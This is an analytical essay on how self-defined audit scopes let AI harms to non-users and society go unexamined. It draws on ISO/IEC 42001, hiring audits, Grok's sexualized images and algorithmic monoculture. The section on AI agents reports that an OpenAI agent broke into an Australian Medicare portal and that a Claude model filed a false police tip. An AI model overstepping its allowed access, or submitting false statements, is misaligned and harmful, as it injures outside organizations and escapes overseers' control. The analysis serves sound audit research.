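# Self-defined audit scope and AI harms to third parties and society

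## What an audit scope is and who decides it

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a law, a technical standard, or a claim the company has made about itself. The audit scope is the set of products, activities, harms and people the auditor will look at, and the findings apply only to them.

A correct finding can therefore leave out what a reader most wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, regularly tested face recognition software for accuracy but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. It then found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists the episode among the failures of AI auditing. The earlier accuracy figures may well have been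 right, but a Black man worried about being falsely matched to someone else's mugshot could not have learned his own risk from them.

### Basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as systematic work by a qualified party, who examines the records, technology and claims of an organization (the auditee) to assure others that its statements are true or that it meets the relevant standards. The auditor compares evidence, such as test results, logs, documents and interviews, with audit criteria, which are the expectations the auditor applies. The paper also separates verification, which confirms a particular claim, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organization. If an auditor only verifies, the audit's scope is limited to the subjects the company chose to make claims about.

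Some audits examine an organization's management system rather than its AI models. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures the organization uses to handle a subject such as quality or AI risk. An auditor can confirm that these procedures exist and that staff follow them, and still not know whether the product harms anyone.

An externality is a harm that an activity causes to people outside the transaction. When a police force buys face recognition software, the parties to the transaction are the vendor and the police. A person whom officers wrongly arrest because of the software is not a party to it.

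Economists and lawyers call that person a "third party", meaning someone other than the supplier or the customer. Auditors use the term for whoever performs the audit. As Raji and colleagues explain, a company checking its own products performs a first-party audit, a customer or other contract partner performs a second-party audit, and a nominally independent body performs a third-party audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, uses the auditors' sense in its report on "third-party assessments". Brundage and colleagues use the term both for auditors and for people hurt by a faulty system. From here on, "third party" means someone harmed, and "outside auditor" means an auditor from another organization.

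### Who audits, with what access, and what the audit covers

An auditor is independent if they have no reason to please the auditee. Access is what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and observe the outputs, while white-box access includes the model's internal parameters, training procedures and code. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that access has to match the scope of an audit. For instance, an auditor who wants to know whether further training would strip a chatbot of its safeguards benefits from having the model's parameters. But even an independent auditor with full access may not check everything, because neither independence nor access determines what the audit covers.

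An auditor can have access that few outsiders get and still examine only a narrow range of harms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received an unredacted copy of the Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, the model's developer, along with other materials (METR, 2026). But the subject was sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 pilot report treated sabotage as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to later catastrophe. Fraud that people commit with Claude and the model's effect on employment are separate subjects.

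In May 2026, METR (2026), an independent auditor, published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, a single section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a survey about how people used the model was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out certain non-public evidence.

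Proposals for much stronger audits have the same gap. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends perhaps a few weeks on a single system, mostly through black-box access. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors verify continuously, fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance, and can catch deliberate deception. All four levels cover the same categories of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The framework is explicitly not designed to address structural risks, such as the gradual loss of skills in a society that relies on AI for analysis, so an audit could reach the highest level without reporting anything about them. Brundage and colleagues add that they do not oppose auditing such risks, and that a reader could accept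 their framework with a different scope.

### Ways of drawing the boundary

An audit scope usually combines several limits, and each excludes something different from the audit. The examples below draw partly on *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of audit methods for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights nonprofit.

| Boundary | AI example | What it leaves outside |
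|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Brundage and colleagues propose audits of companies that develop frontier models | Companies that only build products on those models |
| Product | The consultancy ORCAA reviewed the documentation of one job-candidate assessment by the hiring-software company HireVue, as Raji and colleagues report | HireVue's other assessments |
| Stage of the life cycle | Government institutes in Britain and the US test models before release, as Brundage and colleagues note | Behavior in real use, and later changes to the product |
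| Kind of harm | METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage | Other harms from the same model |
| Affected group | New York City's bias audits compare demographic categories of job candidates, as Bogen describes | Harm that falls on all candidates alike |
| Period | An outside reviewer checks Meta's quarterly reports on how it delivers ads, also in Bogen | Effects that take years to appear |

In New York City, a formula limits what the audit covers. Local Law 144 requires an "impact ratio" for automated hiring tools, which is the selection rate of each demographic category divided by the rate of the category the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, the second group's ratio is 0.75, below the 80 percent that American employment tests commonly use as a warning line. If a tool instead picks at random and passes 20 percent of every group,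 every ratio is 1, the best possible result. The calculation is accurate, but it doesn't measure harms that all candidates share or harms to people who never became candidates.

Brundage and colleagues call a related mistake an abstraction error: an audit is right about the thing it examined, and someone then reads it as a verdict on the whole company. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product, while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unchecked.
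- The company switches on a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit, so the same model now behaves differently.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe in combination, for example when software chains many model actions together.
- The public interface is secure, but the servers that hold the model's parameters are exposed to theft.

One proposal is to treat the company as the main unit of analysis. An audit would then cover more products and activities, and would catch much of what a single-model test misses, but it would not cover more kinds of harm as a result. An auditor can examine every model and server a company owns and still check only for theft and misuse, for example.

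### Who sets the scope

An audit's scope is self-defined when the auditee chooses it, alone or by contract with the auditor it pays. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue commissioned its audit and controlled what the auditor, ORCAA, would examine. ORCAA did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to accept a legal agreement.

Even a much better contract can leave an audit's scope narrow. Another hiring company, pymetrics, engaged academics for a "cooperative audit". Bogen reports that the researchers published the contract and the budget, that pymetrics paid them through a research grant before it saw the results, and that it could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. These terms protected what the researchers could say about the system they audited, but did not change which system they audited, and Raji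 and colleagues object that pymetrics had helped to frame the questions.

A mandated scope comes from a law, a regulator or a standard, and the auditee cannot narrow it. Legislatures often fix the subject and leave the details to an agency. For example, New York's council required bias audits, and a city rule then specified the ratio to calculate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms. Standards bodies also write requirements, such as the International Organization for Standardization's ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, but a standard mandates a scope only where the auditee has no say in the boundary. Government lawyers can also negotiate a mandated scope, as they did when Meta settled a US Justice Department case about discriminatory housing ads. The two sides agreed on the metrics and wrote them into the settlement. Meta could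 propose the reviewer, but the government could refuse and ask the court to choose another.

Legislators do not always address audit scope. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for organizations that employ AI evaluators and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Newsom asked a group of experts to consider whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit.

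Journalists, academics and campaigners can choose their own questions without asking permission. The Gender Shades study compared the error rates of commercial face analysis software across combinations of gender and skin tone, and Bogen recounts that three major providers then substantially reduced the gaps. But outsiders have poor access. They can usually test only what a company has already released, and sometimes not even that. Raji and colleagues mention that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

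Raji and colleagues compared thirteen American audit schemes, most of them outside AI, by who picks the target, who selects and pays the auditor, what access and qualifications the auditor needs, and what happens after the audit. Nearly all thirteen have specific rules about what the auditor checks, which suggests that letting the auditee choose the scope is unusual. In six of the ten schemes that use outside auditors, including those for toys, organic food and company accounts, the auditee selects and pays a private firm. On independence alone, that looks no better than much of AI auditing. But although a toy maker pays the laboratory that tests its toys, the laboratory must be accredited and must test against federal safety requirements that the toy maker cannot reduce. Every scheme also gives the auditor some way to get confidential information.

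Without those rules, the auditee can choose and pay the auditor, decide the scope and access, and face few consequences afterwards. Raji and colleagues write that the result "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". They compare how the schemes are built, and they call their evidence selective. It cannot establish how much difference scope rules make on their own.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's grid, which Bogen developed, puts scope on one axis and independence on the other. Scope has four levels:

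- *Exploratory* work looks for any harm, including ones nobody has listed.
- *Structured* work goes through a fixed list of harms.
- *Focused* work investigates one harm by several methods, or checks a procedural requirement.
- *Specific* work applies a single metric or test.

An audit's independence is low when a company assesses itself, moderate when an outsider works under contract, and high when the audited organization has no control over the inquiry. Almost any level of independence can be combined with a specific or exploratory approach. For example, Gender Shades was highly independent and very specific, while a company's own staff could do exploratory work with no independence.

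The grid's scope axis measures how much an audit covers, while control over which systems and questions are in scope counts towards independence. This makes it hard to place an auditor who has no financial tie to the auditee but works to a scope the auditee wrote. Treating who the auditor is and who sets the scope as separate questions avoids this difficulty. It also makes the toy laboratory easier to understand, because the client pays the auditor but cannot change the scope.

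A broad scope also has drawbacks. Bogen points out that exploratory work gives an institution great latitude to avoid topics that implicate its own products, whereas a specific test with a threshold can force a company to act. Raji and colleagues go further, arguing that audits should be scoped precisely because no auditor can examine an entire online platform alone. They consider "Is there bias?" a worse question than whether an advertising system violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act. But auditors can only write a precise question about a harm that someone has already thought of. Bogen proposes running both kinds of inquiry so that each informs the other, and having assessors with a narrow brief record relevant impacts that fall outside it.

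## Harm to non-users and harm to society as a whole

A third-party harm is harm to an identifiable person or organization that neither supplies nor uses the AI system. For example, a woman suffers a third-party harm if a stranger uses an image generator to make a fake nude image from her photograph. A systemic harm is harm that many uses or suppliers together cause to a shared system, such as a market, an ecosystem, or the information environment (the news, posts and reference works from which people learn about the world). Fake photographs cause systemic harm if they become so common that people stop believing real ones.

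Both definitions depend on who counts as a user. The user is whoever directs the system for their own purposes on a given occasion. The woman in the photograph may use the same image generator every day, but she is a third party when somebody else uses it to alter her picture.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, describe auditing as a search for behavior that could harm "individuals, groups, or society", and they add that different harms may need audits with different scopes. AI developers more often sort risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do wrong, and accidents, where the system does something nobody wanted. Those words describe how a harm comes about. They don't identify who bears it, so the two ways of sorting cross each other, as these examples show:

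| Who bears the harm | Misuse | Accident | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A chatbot gives a teenager the self-harm instructions he asked for | A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | An adult becomes dependent on a companion app |
| A third party | A man undresses a colleague's photograph | An agent breaks into a government server during a research task | An employer rejects a good applicant because of a low score |
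| A shared system | Hundreds of accounts fill a review site with invented reviews | A popular coding tool puts the same security hole into thousands of programs | Programmers ask a chatbot in private and stop writing public answers |

An audit of misuse and accidents would skip the right-hand column, where the product works as designed and nobody breaks a rule.

### People in images that others request

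Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. Users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the nine days starting that day, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

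The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from roughly the same period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

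Neither total is a count of victims. The Center did not consider the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its figure includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures Grok made from text alone. The Center also counted swimwear as revealing clothing.

X soon limited image creation on the Grok account to paying users, and then said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still made sexualized images of real people. They collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and could analyze 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualized images of real people, made on request. A human annotator confirmed 1,526, or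 3.05 percent of the conversations analyzed. The requester wrote as if they were the person depicted in 57 of the confirmed cases, and the request was about somebody else in the other 1,469.

The Center counted every sexualized image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only images that complied with an explicit request about a real person. The two figures therefore do not show a fall from 65 percent to 3 percent.

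In these cases, the users who typed the requests got what they wanted, so a survey of user satisfaction or a search for distressed users would have found nothing wrong. The objections came from the people in the pictures. Conger and colleagues report that one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under her picture.

A test of user conversations could have found the harm, depending on which conversations the auditor sampled. At the rate Fontana and colleagues measured, a random sample of 100 image conversations would include at least one such case about 95 percent of the time. But image requests made up only about 2.5 percent of the conversations they collected, so an auditor who randomly sampled 1,000 conversations from the whole collection would have missed the harm almost half the time.

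The auditor would also have to look at the pictures, because the written request could look harmless. Some users attached photographs of a person and a costume and asked Grok to swap the clothes. An outsider could only have sampled what was public, and X's January restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that even on X, the company blocked work by AlgorithmWatch on the same problem.

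About 23 percent of the people depicted appeared to be private individuals. This estimate is rough because the AI model that labeled people's public roles matched human labels only 52 percent of the time in a check. If it is close to correct, many of the victims had no publicist or fan base to notice the pictures on their behalf.

### Job applicants

A job applicant is a less obvious third party, because she may type her answers into the assessment software herself. But the employer is the user, because the employer chooses the tool, receives the score and acts on it. Defining the user as whoever operates the software would be odd, because an applicant would then be a user when she takes an online test but a third party when the employer pastes her résumé into a chatbot, even if she loses the same job because of the same bad score.

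In the résumé case, reading the employer's conversations one at a time would show very little. The employer asks for the ten best candidates out of two hundred and gets ten plausible names. The other 190 aren't hired, so nobody learns which of them would have been good. An auditor can find a pattern only by comparing many decisions, as New York's impact ratio does for demographic groups. Even that comparison would not reveal an applicant whom the tool misjudged for a reason unrelated to her group.

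### Organizations that AI agents reached without permission

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents affected outside organizations and no customer was involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct a breach by an internal OpenAI agent. On June 19, the agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

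The harmed party was Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the user was OpenAI's own research team, so the supplier and the user were the same company. An auditor could have read every customer conversation with ChatGPT without finding the incident. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an auditor would have learned little about it from testing the public product. OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days later.

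It is hard to say that anyone directed the model's action in the Philadelphia case. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police learned of the tip from Anthropic in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the site's records, labeled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

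The episode therefore did almost no damage. But a detective could have spent days on a false lead, and a victim's family could have heard about it. An audit that counted only completed harms would score the episode as zero, even though Anthropic's controls had nothing to do with the spam label.

Anthropic had earlier searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models reached the open internet from tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases arose in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic considers such behavior "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". If the company is right, testing ordinary conversations is a poor way to find this harm, and an auditor should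 examine how the developer trains and tests its models. Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's (2026) *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

These disclosures may already have changed what auditors look for. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, developers should make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and an external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This covers one kind of third-party harm. It fits the Medicare break-in well but the Philadelphia tip less well, because anyone may fill in a public form and the harm came from the tip being false.

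### Many employers, one model

Systemic harm is harder to see, because every product may pass its own audit. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one model that gives a person the same score at every employer, the chance is 20 percent. An audit of any single employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

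Economists and computer scientists call the second situation algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied its effect on employers. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator, and all the rankings contain random errors. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, whereas its own evaluator would give it a separate assessment of the remaining candidates.

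In "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants, each using either a shared algorithm or its own human evaluator. They proved that the algorithm can be more accurate than either evaluator, and each firm can do better by adopting it whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had kept their evaluators. This doesn't depend on a bug or a sudden shock. Each firm could commission an honest audit, learn that the algorithm is more accurate than its own evaluator, and be correctly advised to switch.

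Two studies found that real AI systems share mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems for text, images and speech. All the systems failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to an individual system rarely helped with those cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. So an employer cannot count on escaping monoculture by buying from a different supplier.

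Algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms use the same algorithm, has mixed effects on applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, by Peng and Garg, models a market with many firms and many applicants. In the model, a shared algorithm selects worse applicants overall when the errors are well behaved, but more applicants get their first choice of employer, because a person whom every firm ranks highly can pick the firm she likes best. The shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can send out more applications. Some applicants still lose, depending largely on who they are and how much risk they can bear.

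These studies show that AI systems share errors and that shared errors can do damage. None of them followed real applicants through a real labor market or measured how many people these errors have kept out of work.

### The information environment

Researchers have the most data on persuasion, and the results are mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 participants discussed political issues with 19 language models. Additional training in persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

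That is worrying, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for traditional methods, which were much easier to scale up. On those figures, chatbots would make persuasion somewhat cheaper but would not give campaigns mass control over voters.

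Predictions that fake images and recordings would swamp the 2024 elections also held up poorly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that the deceptive content in the other half could have been made cheaply without AI. Their cases come from a public database, which leaves out uses nobody noticed, and models have improved greatly since. Still, anyone proposing to audit for harm to elections should know that researchers did not find the largest feared effect when they first looked for it.

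Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on the site had fallen by about 25 percent relative to its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where fewer people could use ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less helpful.

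Every programmer who switched presumably benefited by getting a faster answer. But the change may harm later readers, who will find fewer public answers, and anyone who wants to train a model on those answers. An audit of the chatbot's answers would record the benefit but not these possible harms.

### Data centers' power and water

Electricity use has a unit of measurement that everyone accepts. *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) calculated that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. A billion such prompts a day would draw an average of 10 megawatts. That is less than many people fear, and people probably don't need to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe.

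But the figure covers only text prompts in one app and leaves out the training of the model, so it understates AI's energy use. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) put the consumption of all the world's data centers at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of all electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Those totals overstate AI's share because they include ordinary computing, from email to video.

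Where data centers use electricity and water matters as much as how much they use in total. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023. That is a tiny share of national water use, but a new data center could still worsen a shortage in a town whose only reservoir is dry.

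### How small contributions pass a threshold

Suppose a regional grid can supply another 1,000 megawatts on the hottest afternoon of the year, and the regulator treats any new data center under 100 megawatts as insignificant. Twelve companies each build one that draws 90 megawatts. Each company truthfully reports in its audit that its project is below the threshold, but together the data centers draw 1,080 megawatts, 80 more than the grid can spare, causing a blackout.

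Lowering the threshold would not reliably fix this. A threshold of 80 megawatts would cover all twelve companies, but they could respond by building a total of fourteen 75-megawatt data centers, which would together draw 1,050 megawatts. No limit on individual projects protects the grid unless somebody also limits the number of projects or adds up their demand. Environmental law has rules for such cumulative effects.

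The same arithmetic applies wherever small contributions add up, although few cases are as easy to count. If a hundred chatbots each spread a few false claims, an auditor would first have to decide whether to count two copies of the same claim once or twice.

### Doubts about auditing systemic harm

Critics of such audits can argue that systemic harm is too vague. "Damage to the information environment" has no unit and no agreed threshold, so an auditor could find it in every system or in none, and a company could satisfy the requirement with a few pages expressing concern. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this worry. It reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments, and found that specific audits had more impact and that those with a diffuse scope seemed less effective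 at holding anyone to account.

The usual reply to this objection is to count something that indicates the vague harm. An auditor can't measure "harm to the labor market", but she can measure how often applicants rejected by one employer's tool are also rejected by the others. She can also count new public answers on a forum, or the megawatts used at four in the afternoon. This answers only part of the objection, because the indicator is always narrower than the harm, and a company that chooses its own indicator will be tempted to choose one that makes it look good. Birhane and colleagues also warn that too narrow a scope can hide the structural causes of a problem.

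Attribution is the more difficult objection. If a thirteenth company builds a 90-megawatt data center on the grid in the earlier example, total demand rises to 1,170 megawatts. If any one company were removed, the other twelve would still draw 1,080 megawatts, enough to cause the blackout, so each of the thirteen can truthfully say that it made no difference. A test based on whether the harm would have occurred without a given company would therefore find none of them responsible, even though there would have been no blackout if none of them had built.

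This is less of a problem in an audit than in a lawsuit, where a court may have to decide who pays. An auditor can report that the company draws 90 megawatts at peak, and the grid operator can add that to the other twelve figures, which a single company's audit cannot supply, however thorough it is. This works if every company measures the same thing over the same period and somebody is responsible for adding up the results.

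It works less well for information and hiring, where contributions interact. Whether one employer's use of a model shuts anyone out depends on which models other employers use, and the employer may have no way to find out. An auditor could still report which model the employer uses and how it scores a standard set of test résumés, so that a regulator could compare results across employers. That comparison would require access to many companies at once, which almost no auditor has.

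Few audits look beyond a product to the communities and surroundings it affects. Birhane and colleagues' sample included only 15 studies of this kind, called ecosystem audits. In one, researchers held workshops about child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and the families involved. In Hartmann and colleagues' account, people with no obligation to the company conduct ecosystem audits after deployment. This timing suits harms that take time to appear, but it means the company releases the product before the audit.

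Birhane and colleagues also think that some harms do not suit audits at all, such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. If a city puts face recognition cameras on its main square, an auditor can check how often the software misidentifies people and whether it does worse for some groups. But she can't easily count the people who stayed away from a protest because of the cameras, since they left no record. Even a good survey of them would not settle whether the city should have the cameras, and making the software more accurate might frighten more people away. Birhane and colleagues look to moral or rights-based arguments for such cases, and regard audits as only one part of holding AI companies to account.

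## How AI certificates draw their boundaries

An AI company can pay a certification body, or certifier, to check its management system against a published standard. If the system passes, the certifier issues a certificate with a scope statement, a sentence or two describing what the certificate covers. The detailed audit report goes to the company, so outsiders usually see only the certificate.

The main standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The European standards body CEN approved the text without modification in March 2026, according to the European edition of *Information technology*.

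### The steps in ISO/IEC 42001

A company starts by describing its situation. Clause 4.1 requires it to consider what its AI systems are for and determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer. It must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue.

Next, the company identifies its "interested parties". The definition covers people and organizations that can influence the company's decisions or actions, those who may be affected by them, and those who only believe they are affected. A woman whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude clearly qualifies, even if she has never heard of the company that made the software. But clause 4.2 leaves it to the company to determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and "which of these requirements will be addressed through the AI management system".

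The company then sets the scope. Under clause 4.3, it "shall determine the boundaries and applicability of the AI management system". It has to consider what it found in the first two steps and write the scope down, but it does not have to include any particular product. ISO 14001, the environmental standard, comes with guidance against leaving significant impacts out of the scope, but clause 4.3 has no such warning.

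The choice of scope affects every later step because, according to a note in ISO/IEC 42001, "organization" means only the part of a larger entity that is in scope. If a company puts only one division in scope and a later clause requires "the organization" to assess harm to society, the company only has to assess the harm from that division.

Clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment. The company identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, assesses their possible consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies", and compares the results with its criteria for acceptable risk. It sets both the objectives and the criteria itself. If none of its objectives concerns people outside the company, its staff could easily overlook harm to them at this step.

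The company also chooses controls, or measures for managing the risks, and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A. It then writes a statement of applicability, listing the controls it considers necessary and justifying what it has included and excluded.

Clause 6.1.4 of the standard also requires an impact assessment. The company must determine what the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, and then consider the results in its risk assessment. It must repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. The guidance annex, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), gives examples of effects on society, including greenhouse gas emissions, access to employment, and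 "misinformation for political gain".

These are broad requirements. A company that put all its products in scope and followed clause 6.1.4 conscientiously would have to consider most of the harms described so far, including fake nudes, rejected job applicants and the water its data centers use.

Finally, the certifier audits the management system in two stages. It studies the documents in stage 1, then checks in stage 2 whether the company puts them into practice and "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies reproduces this wording from the rules for certifiers in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). According to a note in the rules, a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The certificate normally runs for three years, with a smaller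 surveillance audit in each of the first two.

### Where a harm can still drop out

A company omits a product most completely by leaving it out of the scope under clause 4.3. The certified management system then does not have to include an impact assessment, a list of risks or any controls for that product. The company may still have all of these, but the certificate is not evidence that it does.

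Even when a product is inside the scope, the company can leave a harm from it unaddressed if it judges the harm insignificant. Suppose a company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood, multiplies the two numbers, and acts on any risk that scores 10 or more. Its image generator makes two million pictures a day, and one in 1,000 is a fake nude of a real person. The staff give this a severity of 4. If they judge likelihood per picture, one in 1,000 sounds unlikely, so they give it a 2. The risk scores 8, and the company does nothing. If they judge likelihood per day instead, they give it a 5, because the same rate produces 2,000 fake nudes a day, and the risk scores 20.

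An auditor could object to the first calculation, because clause 6.1.2 requires a method that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results". But the standard has no scale of its own and no number of victims above which a risk becomes unacceptable. Management can also formally accept whatever risk remains after the company has applied its controls.

A company can also exclude a control if it can justify doing so, and one permitted justification is that its risk assessment did not find the control necessary. One control in Annex A requires a way for interested parties, such as the woman in the photograph, to report adverse impacts. If the company gives fake nudes a low risk score, it can therefore exclude the complaint channel that might have revealed that the score was wrong.

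A company that declares Annex A's control for assessing effects on society unnecessary must still assess those effects under clause 6.1.4, which is mandatory. The examples in the guidance annex are easier to skip. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition states that companies need not justify in the statement of applicability which guidance they follow. A company could therefore assess its effects on society, leave out misinformation, and not have to explain why in that document.

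Even a company that adopts every control may do little for some third parties. The control on communicating incidents requires a plan for telling "users of the AI system". When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the victim, an Australian government agency, was not using the agent. Another control requires a company to determine what it is obliged to report to interested parties. This could cover such an agency, but only as far as the company concludes that it has an obligation.

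### Guidance on impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 is short, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, 2025), explains how to carry it out. That standard has chapters on identifying people whom a system affects directly, identifying other interested parties, and setting thresholds for sensitive uses, along with a list of types of harm and benefit and a template. A company that used all of this would be much less likely to overlook non-users.

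ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is guidance, so a company can ignore it and still hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It also leaves the main choices to the company. The final draft advises the organization to define the scope of each assessment, which may be a whole system or one component. A company may assess only "high-risk" systems, in which case it should document what counts as high-risk and may use a shorter assessment to sort its systems. This is a sensible way to avoid long assessments of low-risk systems such as spam filters, but a company that defines "high-risk" too narrowly will never fully assess some systems that hurt people.

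### Whether a certifier may refuse a misleading scope

A certifier may refuse such a scope, and in some cases must. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, lets a certifier decline an application and requires the certificate to describe the scope "without being misleading or ambiguous". The client proposes the certificate's scope, but the certifier sets the audit's scope after discussing it with the client.

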